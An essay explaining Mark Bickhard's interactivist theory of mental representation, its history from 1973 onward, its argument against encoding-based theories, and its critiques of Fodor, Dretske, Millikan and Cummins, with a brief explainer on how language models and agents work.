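# Recursive self-maintenance and the interactivist account of representation

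## The question the theory answers, and the ideas it relies on

Interactivism is a theory of mental representation that the American philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard has worked on since the early 1970s. It aims to explain how a physical system, such as an animal, can have inner states that are about the world around it and that can be true or false.

Many physical things carry traces of other things. A tree adds a ring in most years, so a forester can count the rings in a stump and learn the tree's age. But nothing in the tree reads the rings, as Martínez (2025) points out in *Mental Representation*, so they represent nothing to the tree. A pedestrian who sees a cab coming, by contrast, is in a state that is about the cab for her. She uses that state when she steps back or raises an arm, and if she has mistaken a private car for a cab, she may well find out. Bickhard asks what would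 make an inner state of a system be about something, and true or false, for the system itself and not only for an observer who can compare the system with its surroundings.

In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2009) argues that representation arises in systems that keep themselves in existence by switching between activities as conditions change. A bacterium does this when it swims or tumbles depending on the sugar around it. When such a system begins an activity, it anticipates how the activity will go. The anticipation can fail, and the system can register the failure. Bickhard considers this the simplest form of truth and falsehood.

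### Mark Bickhard and the traditions behind him

Bickhard was born in 1945 and grew up in Wichita, Kansas. He writes in *Biographical Statement* that "very early adolescent crises" left him worrying about how he could know that there is a world out there and that killing people is wrong. These worries about knowledge and norms run through all his later work. He took a degree in mathematics at the University of Chicago and then, according to his *Vita* (2016), a doctorate there in human development in 1973, with a dissertation called *A Model of Developmental and Psychological Processes*. He spent eighteen years in educational psychology at the University of Texas at Austin, which refused him tenure three times before granting it. Since 1990 he has held a chair of "Cognitive Robotics and the Philosophy of Knowledge" at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania. Donald Campbell, the psychologist from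 whom he took the example of the bacterium, created the post with Norman Melchert, according to *Mark Bickhard's Home Page*.

The theory began as a fairly narrow account of representation and cognition. In the preface to *The Whole Person* (2025), Bickhard recalls that this account conflicted with the standard views in neighbouring fields such as linguistics, so he had to either give it up or work out replacements for those views. He chose to replace them, and the book extends the theory to perception, learning, emotion, language and ethics.

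The theory draws on two older traditions. One is pragmatism, the American school of philosophy that began with Charles Sanders Peirce in the nineteenth century. Pragmatists tie the meaning of an idea to the difference it makes in action. Bickhard calls his approach "roughly Pragmatic", and his collaborator Robert Campbell traces its treatment of representation and error to Peirce in *Giving Naturalism a Chance* (2014).

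The other is the work of Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who studied how children come to know the world by acting on it. A child can look at the front of a toy block, turn it over to see the back, drop it, chew it, or leave it in the toy box and fetch it later. On Piaget's account, to represent the block is to grasp these possibilities and how each can lead to the others. In *Interactivism*, Bickhard adopts this account and restates it in his own terms, though he disagrees with Piaget on other matters.

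### Representation, content and misrepresentation

A representation is something in a system that stands for something else, often outside the system. For example, the pedestrian's perception of the cab is in her head and the cab is in the street, but her behaviour can fit the cab because of that perception.

Content is what a representation conveys about its object. If one note reads "the milk is off" and another reads "the milk is fine", both about the same carton, they have the same object but different content. Bickhard deliberately distinguishes the two. Lundh (2025) explains in *Book review* that Bickhard's model has three terms where many others have two: the representation, its content, and the thing it represents.

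Content has a truth value, meaning that it can be true or false. A note that reads "the milk is off" is false if the milk is fresh. Many things that people call signs cannot be false in this way. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a girl called Colleen. Her spots mean measles only if measles caused them, so they cannot mean measles when she doesn't have it. But the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has measles. Thoughts are like the sentence, since a person can think that Colleen has measles when she is well.

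Thoughts differ from sentences in how they get their meaning. The percent sign means percent, and a red octagon means that drivers must stop, only because people have agreed on these meanings. Philosophers call such meaning derived, and Bickhard calls a stand-in that borrows its content in this way an encoding. The people who made the agreement could already think about percentages and junctions. If their thoughts also needed someone else to supply a meaning, the explanation would never end. So anyone who wants to explain thought in physical terms has to find a kind of content that a system has without an interpreter.

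Attempts to do this tend to run into trouble with misrepresentation. Suppose that a state in somebody's brain represents whatever causes it. Dogs cause the state, so it represents dogs. Then a fox causes it too, and the person takes the fox for a dog. Everyone would call this a mistake, but the proposal can't count it as one, because foxes are now among the causes, so the state represents dogs-or-foxes and is true of the fox. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem, a disjunction being a statement of the form "A or B". Bickhard describes the difficulty as a missing third case. If the link that constitutes the representation holds, the representation exists and is correct, and if the link fails, there is no representation. The theorist also needs to allow for a representation that exists and is false.

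One natural repair is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. For example, twelve tree rings indicate twelve years provided that no severe drought or fire stopped the tree from growing. But the people reading the stump chose ordinary weather as the condition that matters. Martínez raises the same doubt about V4, a region of the visual brain whose activity many neuroscientists think represents colour. If scientists choose the conditions under which that activity counts as accurate, their theory describes what it represents for them, when they wanted to know what it represents for the brain's owner.

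Bickhard also requires that the system itself be able to discover, at least sometimes and perhaps unreliably, that one of its representations is wrong. He calls this system-detectable error. The person in the field can detect hers when she whistles, the animal bolts into the hedge, and she realises that it was not a dog. Bickhard argues that without some such capacity, an animal could not use its mistakes to correct its behaviour, and so could not learn from them.

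### Facts and norms

To call a belief false is to say that it has gone wrong in some way. Philosophers use the word "normativity" for the fact that things can go right or wrong, succeed or fail, be true or false. For example, the heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The noise can be useful to a doctor, but pumping is what the heart is for, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning.

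An animal's beliefs can be wrong, but it is hard to see where the standard that makes them wrong comes from. A clock that loses ten minutes a day obeys the laws of mechanics as strictly as an accurate one, and a complete description of its gears would not contain the word "slow". The clock is slow by the standard of people who want to know the time. There may be nobody outside the animal to set a standard for its beliefs.

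An argument that philosophers trace to David Hume, the Scottish thinker of the eighteenth century, seems to show that no pile of facts could ever yield a norm. Hume did not work out the details himself. Bickhard gives the usual reconstruction:

1. The premises of an argument contain only factual terms, terms for what is the case.
2. If the conclusion contains a term that the premises lack, such as "ought", somebody must have introduced it by a definition that uses terms already available.
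3. One can therefore replace the new term, wherever it occurs, with the words that define it, and repeat this until only the original terms remain.
4. Those terms were all factual, so the conclusion is factual too.

The reasoning isn't specific to "ought". Bickhard observes that it would rule out anything new except rearrangements of what the premises already contain. He rejects the third step because he thinks some kinds of definition don't let a reader replace the new words with the old ones.

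If the gap were real, a philosopher would have few choices. Descartes accepted two kinds of substance, mind and matter. Hegel tried to account for everything in terms of mind, and Hobbes in terms of matter. Bickhard regards the view that there are only particles, facts and causes as the dominant one for most of the twentieth century, but remarks in Lehigh University's *From Substances to Processes* that "nobody's ever been able to make good on that". He holds that norms are real and emerged when physical processes became organised in certain ways. Nothing in the universe represented anything some thirteen billion years ago, and many things do now, so he thinks a theory of representation has to allow that representation began at some point.

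### Equilibrium and distance from it

Bickhard's theory concerns processes that stay far from thermodynamic equilibrium. A hot cup of tea gives off heat until it is as warm as the room. The tea and the room are then in equilibrium, and the tea will not warm up again unless something supplies energy.

Many durable things persist without a supply of energy or matter. An atom can last for billions of years in isolation. Bickhard calls this energy-well stability. Just as a ball stays at the bottom of a well until something hits it hard enough to throw it out, an atom stays intact until something hits it hard enough to break it up.

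Other things last only as long as energy or matter flows through them. When a cook heats a shallow pan of water evenly from below, the water can begin to circulate in a regular pattern of six-sided cells, with warm water rising and cooler water sinking. Physicists call these Bénard cells, and they disappear when the stove is turned off. Robert Campbell uses them as a simple case of something new emerging from a physical process. Ilya Prigogine, who won the 1977 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on such structures, called them dissipative. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* describes them as stable to perturbations but dependent on exchanging energy with their environment.

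The practical test for a far-from-equilibrium process is isolation. A pebble sealed in a box will still be there in a thousand years, but a mouse sealed in a box will soon die, even though the box still holds all its atoms. Bickhard traces the origin of norms to this asymmetry. What happens to a far-from-equilibrium process can help it persist or fail to, and he defines serving a function as helping such a process persist.

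The Bénard cells do not help supply the heat that sustains them. A candle flame does help sustain itself, because its heat melts the wax it burns, so Bickhard calls it self-maintenant. An organism can also change its behaviour when its circumstances change, and so maintain itself in conditions where its earlier behaviour would have killed it. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance.

### Language models and agents

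None of these definitions mentions brains or cells, so the question about inner states applies to machines too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who explain content by causes generally presuppose that anyone who built a genuinely thinking computer would have to give some of its internal parts underived content through physical conditions alone. Among machines, the question now comes up most often for language models.

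A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of existing text by comparing its probabilities at each point with the token that actually follows. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one hundredth. The training procedure repeatedly shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average error. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. After this initial training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers, a person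 or an automatic check scores them, and the training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Refinement after the initial training accounts for a growing share of recent improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international expert report. When training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

On its own, such a model only turns text into more text. Developers make it an agent by placing it inside an ordinary program that runs in a loop and gives it tools. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent why customers cannot pay on her website. The model outputs a request, in a fixed format, to open the site's error log. The program recognises the format, opens the file and adds its contents to the text the model receives on the next pass. The model may then output a change to a line of code. The program makes the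 change, runs a test payment and gives the model the result as text. Since a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, many agents also have a memory, often files in which the model stores notes for later passes or later days. The loop stops when the model outputs a final answer or the program reaches a set limit on the number of steps or the cost.

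## 1973 to 1983: representation as anticipating how an interaction will go

Bickhard had an account of representation about twenty years before he had one of self-maintenance. Bickhard (2016) dates the steps in *Inter- and En- activism*. His 1973 dissertation described an organism and its surroundings as two machines, each of which supplies the other's input. By 1980 he had recognised that a system's indications of further interactions can be true or false, and in 1983 he moved from the machines to dynamical systems. The argument that norms arise in far-from-equilibrium processes dates from 1993. The dissertation did call knowing "an intrinsic characteristic of any living system", but Bickhard's reason was that living things are open to their surroundings and interact with them. Campbell gives much the same order, counting interactive representation among the oldest parts of the theory and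 the turn from artificial systems towards organisms among the newer ones.

### Two coupled machines

The machines of 1973 were Moore machines, which are abstract devices with a finite number of states. At each step, a Moore machine takes in a symbol and moves to a new state, which depends on the symbol and the previous state. It also puts out a symbol, which depends only on its state. If someone picks a starting state and one or more final states, the machine becomes a recogniser of any string of symbols that takes it from the start to a final state. A keypad lock whose code is 4719 recognises 4719 in this sense.

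Bickhard joined two such machines, so that the output of each was the input of the other. He treated one as the system and the other as its environment. If *s* is the state of the system and *e* the state of the environment, the pair runs according to two rules:

s(t+1) = F( s(t), output of e(t) )

e(t+1) = G( e(t), output of s(t) )

The keypad lock gets its input from whoever presses its keys. The coupled system gets its input from changes in the environment that its own output helps to cause. So when it reaches a final state, we can infer something about the environment as well as about a string of symbols. Bickhard remarked that this could be described as either detecting or constructing a situation. A burglar who tries doors until one opens has detected an unlocked door, while a thermostat that runs the heating until it reaches its "warm" state has made the room warm.

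He also allowed for several recognisers in one system, with the final state of one leading into the starting state of another. One recogniser might then test whether the conditions are right for the next to begin. In 1973 this described how the parts of a system can work together. The idea that such a link can carry a claim about the world came in 1980.

### Ending in state A or in state B

Bickhard's usual illustration is a subsystem that interacts with its environment and can end in only two states, A and B. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a pressure switch on its front bumper might have a subsystem that rolls it forward for a second. If the switch closes on the way, the subsystem ends in state A. Otherwise it ends in state B.

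This sorts every place the robot might be into two kinds. Walls, chair legs, a sleeping dog and a human foot all lead to A. Nothing in the robot records what these have in common. A place is an "A-type environment", in Bickhard's phrase, only because the subsystem ends in A there. He calls this sorting differentiation. State A represents nothing about the place, so it can't be false. An engineer would call a switch that jams shut a fault, but for the robot it is one more situation that leads to A.

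The robot can also link one interaction to another. Whenever the subsystem ends in A, the robot sets up an indication that another interaction is available, in which it turns left 90 degrees, rolls forward for a second and ends in B. This indication is about the robot's current location, and it may be wrong. Along a straight wall it will usually be right. In a corner the robot turns, rolls into the second wall and ends in A. The robot had indicated B but reached A, and both states are inside it, so it can register the mismatch without an observer.

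Let *f(e)* be the outcome of the first interaction in environment *e*, and *g(e)* the outcome of the second, started from wherever the first one ended. Whenever the robot reaches A, *f(e)* = A by definition. The indication adds that *g(e)* = B, which is true of some environments where the robot reaches A and false of others. Bickhard makes the same point in a footnote, saying that the categories themselves have no truth value, but an indication that a system in one category is also in another does. He thinks that all representation rests on indications of this kind.

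The robot probably still falls short of the standard in later versions of the theory, which also require that its failures matter to it. The 1980 account does not yet include this requirement. It explains how a state can be true or false of the environment when no single state has meaning on its own.

### Contact and content

Bickhard's favourite example is a frog. Suppose that the frog's eyes and brain end in state A mostly when there is a fly in a certain direction, and that A sets up an indication that the frog can flick its tongue that way and eat. The frog would starve if A and flies didn't go together, but it doesn't need to represent the fact that they do. Bickhard says that the frog has contact with the fly, meaning that its visual system is in fact interacting with the fly. The content is what the indication implies about the situation, namely that this flick of the tongue will lead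 to eating.

An interaction will go as indicated only if certain conditions hold, and the indication presupposes these conditions without stating them. *Beyond the mirror* (2024), a restatement of the theory for developmental psychologists, gives the example of reaching for a coffee cup. Someone who does this expects to lift the cup, which presupposes that the cup is in one piece, even if she hasn't thought about breakage. She also presupposes that nobody has glued the cup to the table or just taken it out of a kiln, and the list could go on forever. Bickhard infers that such content has no explicit bound. He also thinks this explains the frame problems of artificial intelligence, which arise when programmers try to write down everything that bears on an action.

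Contact and content are easy to confuse in the senses. Textbooks of physiological psychology have chapters on "sensory encoding", which describe, for example, cells in the visual system that respond to lines at a particular angle. On Bickhard's view, these cells only differentiate scenes that have such lines from scenes that don't, and do not represent the lines. He treats this as a limiting case of interaction, in which the system takes in input but produces no output. An animal needs such contact to set up the right indications, but the content lies in the indications.

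He adds that little perception is passive even at the start, since animals move their eyes, heads and hands to find things out. He therefore defines perception by its purpose, as the interactions an organism engages in mainly to learn what else it could do. By this definition, a doctor reading an X-ray is perceiving, and so is a chemist testing a powder to identify it.

Because of this distinction, the theory gives the frog a much thinner content than a biologist would, since a biologist would say that the frog sees a fly and the theory's content includes nothing about insects. This may well be correct for frogs. But people clearly do represent flies, cups and each other, so Bickhard has to show how representations of things can be built up from contents as thin as "this interaction is available".

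### Why the machines had to go

The robot in the example rolls forward for a second, but a Moore machine cannot express a second because the *t* in the two rules only counts steps. The machine goes through the same sequence of states whether a step takes a microsecond or an hour. A designer can add a clock and have the machine count its ticks, but nothing in the formalism requires the ticks to be evenly spaced. Animals depend on timing, and a frog that flicks its tongue in the right direction but half a second late misses the fly.

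Bickhard was still writing about automata in 1982, when he contributed an article called "Automata Theory, Artificial Intelligence, and Genetic Epistemology" to a journal issue on Piaget, according to his list *Publications Chronologically*. He dates the change to the following year and to Bickhard and Richie (1983), *On the Nature of Representation*, a book about the perceptual theory of the American psychologist James Gibson. A dynamical system is a set of quantities together with rules for how they change over time, usually differential equations. The two rules for the coupled machines then become:

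ds/dt = F(s, e)

de/dt = G(e, s)

Here *t* is ordinary time, so the description includes the speed and rhythm of an interaction. The description can use a region where the system settles instead of a final state. Bickhard still uses the two-outcome case in his later papers, but only because it is easier to discuss.

### From the frog's choice to a web of possibilities

When a bacterium detects the sugar concentration falling, it tumbles. The detection triggers the action directly, without any choice between options. A frog with one fly on its left, another on its right and a worm in front of it has to keep track of all three possibilities and pick one. Bickhard thinks representation began to grow more complex when animals faced choices like this, because indicating what an animal could do became separate from selecting what it would do.

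Each indication includes an expected outcome, which the frog can use to choose what to do. If it is hungry, it may go for the nearer fly, and if the shadow of a hawk crosses the pond, it may jump into the water. The expected outcome has to be an internal state of the frog, such as the one that normally follows eating. If the frog had to represent an outcome in the pond to have the indication, the theory would be using representation to explain representation.

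The frog's indications branch, since one situation offers several possibilities. They are also conditional. The frog is organised so that detecting a fly on its left would lead it to set up an indication of eating to the left, and it is organised this way even when no fly is there. Indications can also form sequences, because one interaction may create the conditions for the next. For example, opening the refrigerator door makes it possible to get a drink.

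In a complex animal the indications form a large web, most of which concerns conditions that don't currently hold. Bickhard calls this web the animal's situation knowledge, its knowledge of what it could do in its present situation and in those it could reach from there. The animal must constantly revise this web. Once the man has drunk the last bottle, opening the door no longer leads to a drink. If he drives out to a forest, the refrigerator is still in the web but many more steps away. Time alone can also change the web, since milk goes off. Bickhard calls building and updating the web apperception, an old philosophical term that he uses in this special sense. Perception is then any interaction an organism undertakes mainly for apperception.

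### The toy block, and what comes from Piaget

In interactivist terms, the toy block that Piaget's child plays with is a part of this web with two special properties. The first is that every possibility in it can be reached from every other. A block on a table shows its top face. The child can bring up any of the four sides with a quarter turn and the bottom with two, and she can always return to the top. An egg lacks this property, because once she drops it, nothing she does can bring back the view of a whole egg.

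The other property is that the whole group of possibilities survives most events. The child can throw the block or leave the room, and all the views and turns are still available once she takes the steps that lead back to them. Burning or crushing the block does eliminate them, and these limits help show what a block is.

Bickhard says he could borrow Piaget's model of the block because both theories start from action. His underlying claim, that all of this is representation because indications are true or false, does not come from Piaget. The two also differ on reflection. Piaget thought children move from one stage of thinking to the next through a process he called reflecting abstraction. Bickhard's process resembles it, but he calls the two strongly different. In his model, reflection requires a second system that interacts with the first.

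### The number three and the levels of knowing

Bickhard chose the number three as a test because a number, unlike a block, seems to offer nothing to interact with. He starts from a simple routine that a complex animal or machine might contain. The routine tries a given way of reaching a goal three times, then hands over to some other process. It has threeness in it, as a three-legged stool does, but the system that runs it has no access to that fact because the system interacts with the world and not with itself.

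A second system that interacts with the first much as the first interacts with the world could distinguish routines in the first system that stop after three attempts from those that stop after two or five. Bickhard concludes that the second system can represent properties such as being an instance of three. His model places abstract things in the organisation of the lower system, where the second system can interact with them.

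This conclusion is slightly premature by the theory's own standard. A state that the second system reaches whenever the first makes three attempts is only a differentiation, like state A in the robot. It would acquire content if it set up a further indication, for instance that if the first system makes one attempt for each cup on a certain tray, the attempts and the cups will run out together. The example omits this indication. It also doesn't explain how someone could represent large numbers, since nobody has a routine that makes 1,003 attempts. A thinker could presumably represent them by representing the operation of adding one more, but that operation is a property of the second system, so representing it would take a third level.

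The theory allows for further levels. Campbell describes the arrangement as one Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, riding on another. He holds that a creature needs to evolve only one additional physical level, which can then also function as a third level that knows the second, a fourth that knows the third, and so on without limit. Each level a person reaches has properties that only a higher level can represent.

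Interactivists have tried to test whether there is such a step in children. They argue that a child can push a block but cannot push the relation between two blocks, any more than she can push a number. A toddler who goes to fetch a hidden toy acts as if the toy had continued to exist. On this account she presupposes its continued existence without representing it, and she will need the second level to represent it. *Beyond the mirror* reports a test that Jedediah Allen and Bickhard devised in 2018 with this in mind. An adult holds a block at an angle of 45 degrees and asks the child whether it will fall or stay up when released. The adult does the same with another block, then leans the two blocks against each other and asks again. Three-year-olds got the question about the leaning blocks wrong, while children of four and five almost always got it right. In a follow-up study, Allen and colleagues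 added a second reflection task and measures of working memory, inhibition and mental flexibility, and concluded that those general abilities did not explain the results.

The finding fits the theory's prediction that a new ability appears at about three and a half or four and shows up across unrelated tasks. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism the theory proposes. The way children think about relations evidently changes around that age, but a child's answer about two leaning blocks is not enough to tell whether the change consists of one part of the brain beginning to interact with another.

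### A star as the hardest case

On this account, a number is at least present in the thinker's own activity, whereas a star is neither present there nor within reach. The nearest star after the Sun is more than four light-years away, so nobody will ever be able to handle it to see its other side.

Part of the case is easy to explain, because people do interact with starlight when they look up, move their eyes, wait for a cloud to pass or point a telescope. If reading an X-ray is perception, then so is reading a telescope image. Someone who knows the night sky expects to find Sirius again tomorrow, and after a trip to the next town. These possibilities are connected somewhat as the views of the block are, although there are fewer of them and she can do nothing to the star itself.

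Suppose a star 500 light-years away collapsed 200 years ago. The light it emitted before then will keep arriving for another 300 years, so anything anyone on Earth does tonight will turn out just as it would if the star were still burning. Yet the belief that it is still burning is false. If content consisted only of expectations about tonight's interactions, the theory would imply that the belief is true.

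A defender can reply that the web includes interactions after tonight. Astronomers in 300 years will see the star go out, so the two cases do differ in what would happen in some possible interaction. But this reply doesn't work for everything. An animal that died a hundred million years ago and left no trace had some colour, and no interaction anyone could now have depends on which colour it was.

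It would be better to rely on what an interaction presupposes, since presuppositions concern the world and not the observer's experience. But looking at the star tonight presupposes little more than that its light arrives, which can happen whether the star is living or dead. The rest of the web of interactions rules out some alternatives, such as a planetarium lamp, which the observer can rule out by walking outside. But the web can't distinguish between two possibilities that make no difference to any interaction in it, so a problem like that of the fox mistaken for a dog remains for distant objects.

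The levels of knowing offer a way to go further. A person who has watched lanterns dim as they move away can, at the second level, represent the relation between distance and brightness and apply it to distances she will never travel. She could then represent a star as something like the Sun but much farther away. She also learns from other people, and interactivists regard talk as a form of interaction in its own right. *Beyond the mirror* makes the related point that a toddler can talk about clouds, but only a child who can reflect can consider the hidden causes of what they do.

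This seems the most promising answer, but it does not explain how a claim about relations among a person's own interactions becomes a claim about an object that none of them reaches. The second level interacts with the first level, not with the star, so its anticipations are right or wrong depending on what happens in the person. Campbell concedes that the theory's answers so far tend to be "generalized and programmatic", which fairly describes what it can offer here.

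## 1983 to 1995: the argument against encodings, and what it said about AI

Bickhard's objection to the textbook phrase "sensory encoding" is part of a more general argument, which was in print by 1983 in his book with Richie on Gibson. He argues against the idea that a state in somebody's head represents a thing because the two correspond, for example because the thing causes the state or because they share a structure. Bickhard argues that a state that represented things this way could only be an encoding, with borrowed content. He calls the assumption that all representation works this way "encodingism", and by 1995 he was using the argument against it to criticise the whole field of artificial intelligence.

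### Borrowed content

A telegraph wire can carry dots and dashes but not letters, so a telegraphist sends three dots for the letter "s". Computers use binary codes for similar reasons. Bickhard regards such codes as useful and sometimes essential, but points out that they change only the form of a message. Three dots stand for "s" because telegraphists already know the dots, the letter and the rule that pairs them, so nobody could learn the alphabet just by listening to the clicks.

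He infers that encodings can't be the basic kind of representation:

1. An encoding gets its content from whatever it stands in for.
2. So whatever it stands in for must already have content.
3. If every representation were an encoding, each would depend on another for its content, and the borrowing would go round in a circle or never end.
4. Some representations do have content.
5. Therefore some representations are not encodings.

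These premises are all hard to reject. Someone who reads no Hungarian can look up word after word in a Hungarian dictionary and find only more Hungarian. But Fodor and Fred Dretske, another American philosopher whom Bickhard criticises, hold that a state gets its content from causes or correlations in nature, not from a code that people agreed on. So Bickhard also has to show that a state with such a natural link still depends on an interpreter as much as the three dots do.

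### What a natural link leaves out

Fusion in the Sun releases neutrinos, which physicists count with detectors deep in mines, where the rock blocks most other radiation. The count depends on what happens in the Sun, without any convention linking the two. Yet Bickhard maintains that the count encodes facts about fusion only for physicists who already know about the count, about fusion and about how they are related. A miner who found the figures on a sheet of paper could not tell from them that they concerned the Sun. Bickhard thinks the same holds for the optic nerve, since nothing in its activity indicates that a face or a lamp caused it.

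Psychologists often describe the senses as transducers, which convert light or sound into nerve signals. Bickhard replies that this conversion is a causal process and adds no content to the signals. Fodor, whose views Bickhard otherwise opposes, wrote in 1987 that "we haven't got a ghost of a Naturalistic theory" about encoding.

The mine example does not quite establish Bickhard's conclusion, though. Physicists need to know what the count depends on because they use it as evidence, but a frog doesn't use its optic nerve as evidence of anything, and Bickhard thinks it can catch flies without representing the link between its visual states and flies. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about the count and still hold that a natural link gives a state content once that state guides an animal's behaviour.

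That proposal would still have to pick out one cause among many. When a woman looks at a table, the table causes activity in her visual brain, but so do events in her retina, the light in front of her eyes and quantum events at the table's surface. Earlier causes include the carpenter, the sunlight that grew the wood and the exploding star that produced some of its atoms. Bickhard asks which of these the activity represents. This problem arises even for a single glance, unlike the problem of the dog and the fox, in which different things cause the same state on different days. Bickhard objects that the proposals for choosing the table take the viewpoint of someone who can see both the woman and the table.

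He uses an argument from Piaget against theories that rely on resemblance. If a child's idea of a block were a copy of the block, she would have to know the block already to make the copy. As stated, this is too quick, since a camera copies a block without knowing anything. But the photograph represents nothing to the camera, whereas the child must be able to use her copy. If she can use it only by recognising what it shows, she already needs the knowledge it was supposed to give her.

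Bickhard thinks all these theories lead to a regress of interpreters. Suppose someone ties a knot in her handkerchief to remind herself to buy milk. The same knot could stand for a dentist's appointment, so she has to remember what it stands for. If that memory were another knot, she would need something to interpret it, and so on. Philosophers call an imaginary interpreter inside the head a homunculus.

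In Bickhard's terms, the knot has only an external relation to its content. A relation is internal when a thing could not be what it is without that relation. An arc of a circle, for example, could not be that arc without its relation to the circle's centre. Bickhard requires the relation between a representation and its content to be internal, so that nobody has to add the content afterwards.

Around 1900, British idealists such as F. H. Bradley went further and held that everything is internally related to everything else, including a representation to the thing it represents. This implies that if a person changes her mind about a mountain, the mountain changes too. Bertrand Russell reacted by avoiding internal relations as far as he could. Bickhard's model has three terms, so the content can be internal to the representation without the mountain changing when she changes her mind.

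### Detecting one's own errors

Bickhard's requirement that a system be able to detect some of its own errors conflicts with an old sceptical argument. According to that argument, a person would have to step outside her own mind to compare a belief with the world. She can't, because any further look gives her only another representation, so she can never discover that a belief of hers is false.

Many philosophers set this argument aside as unanswerable. Bickhard thinks they shouldn't, because he holds that learning depends on detecting errors. Animals do learn, so in his view a theory of representation that leads to the sceptic's conclusion must be wrong.

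His own answer is that the comparison happens inside the system, as it does when the robot vacuum cleaner indicates state B and ends in state A. This meets only part of the sceptic's worry, because it explains how a system can find out that an interaction has not gone as anticipated, but not how it could find out why. A jammed bumper switch would affect the robot just as a wall does.

Bickhard derives further conditions from this one. The system must be able to use the content of a representation and compare that content with what it represents. The content must be internal to the representation, because otherwise the regress begins. Such content must also be able to arise in a world that had none. He thinks that none of the standard theories, four of which he discusses, meets these conditions.

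### Fodor, Dretske, Millikan and Cummins

Fodor tried to solve the disjunction problem by looking at how mistakes depend on correct uses. On a dark night, a horse may trigger someone's "cow" state. The horse would not trigger it if cows didn't, but cows would trigger it even if horses didn't. Fodor therefore proposed that the state means cow and that the horse triggers it by mistake. Bickhard's counterexample is a poison molecule that fits a receptor on a nerve cell because it mimics one of the body's own chemical messengers. The poison could not dock there if the messenger couldn't, but the messenger could dock even if the poison couldn't. The dependence is the same, but the cell has no false belief about which molecule has arrived. Fodor could restrict his proposal to mental states, but he would then need a separate account of which states are mental. Bickhard adds that even a successful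 version would leave people unable to detect their errors, because the content would depend on what would happen in countless situations to which they have no access.

Dretske's account relies on learning. Suppose that a light comes on whenever pressing a lever will deliver food, and a rat learns to press the lever when it sees the light. According to Dretske, an internal state of the rat comes to cause the pressing because it indicates (roughly, correlates with) the availability of food, and the state then represents that food is available. Bickhard denies that this "because" can be causal. He argues that the rat has no access to the correlation, so the correlation can have no effects inside the rat, and that only an observer who can see both the rat and the apparatus knows about it. He reads Dretske as treating representation as something people attribute to an animal when doing so best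 explains its behaviour, much as money depends on how people regard it. But those people must already be able to represent things, so the regress begins again.

Bickhard goes too far when he denies that the correlation has any effect. Food came when the rat pressed with the light on, and each delivery strengthened its tendency to press. If the light and the food had not gone together, the rat's brain would be different now. But the rat can't consult this history. If the experimenter disconnects the lever, the rat can register only that the food hasn't come.

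The American philosopher Ruth Millikan has the theory closest in structure to Bickhard's, since she also explains biological function first and then builds representation on it. For her, content depends on evolutionary history. A frog's visual state might be about food because similar states led its ancestors to food, and the state would then be false when a pellet sets it off. Bickhard accepts that this allows for error, since content fixed in the past can fail to fit what is in front of the frog now. But he argues that the frog can't compare that content with anything, because it has no access to its ancestors' lives. Even if it had that access, it would first need to represent the thing in front of it, which is what the theory is meant to explain. He also argues that the past as such makes no difference to how an animal works now, an objection he develops against her account of function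 using an example of two identical lions.

Another American philosopher, Robert Cummins, revived the idea that representations share the structure of what they represent. One of his examples is a toy car that takes a card with a winding groove. A peg follows the groove and steers the front wheels. If the shape of the groove matches the route through a maze, the car gets through, so the groove seems to represent the maze. Error is possible because someone may insert the wrong card. Bickhard replies that a card doesn't have a single structure on its own. A car that responded to magnetism along the groove instead of the groove's shape would steer a different course with the same card. Which card is right also depends on the goal. If the goal is to hit a certain wall, the card that takes the car through the maze is wrong, and Cummins doesn't explain what makes something the goal. The Polish philosopher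 Marcin Miłkowski, who defends computational explanations of the mind, agrees at least that nobody can ascribe content to structural representations without considering the system that uses them.

### How much error detection representation needs

Bickhard repeatedly objects that these theories make content inaccessible to the system itself. But people often have beliefs that they can't check. A shopkeeper who takes a perfect forgery for a real banknote believes something false, even if she never finds out. Bickhard can accept this, because he requires only that a system sometimes be able to detect its errors, and she would notice a clumsy forgery. He would have more trouble with a creature that makes a certain kind of mistake and can never notice it.

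Frogs snap at flies, but also at small pellets that move like flies. According to the preprint *representation and rationality*, frogs may be unable to detect failure when they snap at something, if Fodor is right about them. People can detect such failure, as Macbeth does when he reaches for the dagger he sees and grasps nothing.

Bickhard can reply that the frog anticipates only that flicking its tongue will lead to eating. If it misses, it can register the miss, so it meets his requirement. If it swallows a pellet, the interaction has gone as anticipated. But a frog that fills its stomach with lead shot has surely made a mistake. Bickhard can say so only by appealing to conditions that the tongue flick presupposes, such as the object being nourishing. He counts these conditions as part of the content, yet the frog has no more access to them than to the lives of its ancestors. So some of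 the content in his theory is also inaccessible to the system. The remaining difference from Millikan is that these conditions affect this particular frog, which will starve if it eats only pellets.

Bickhard's claim about learning is also open to doubt. A rat presses a lever less often once the food stops coming. To do this, the rat needs a signal that differs between success and failure, and a tendency that the signal can weaken. It doesn't need to compare the content of a representation with the state of the lever. If having such a signal counts as detecting an error in a representation, then an animal whose states had the kind of content that Fodor or Dretske describes could detect errors too. If it doesn't, then animals can learn without meeting Bickhard's requirement. Either way, the fact that animals learn doesn't refute his rivals.

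Bickhard can still claim a simpler link between the signal and the content. On his account, the rat's state is an anticipation that pressing will bring food, so the state is false if no food comes. If the state instead means that food is available, the absence of food shows only that pressing failed. The rat needs a further step to conclude that the state was false, because the food might have been available but stuck in the chute.

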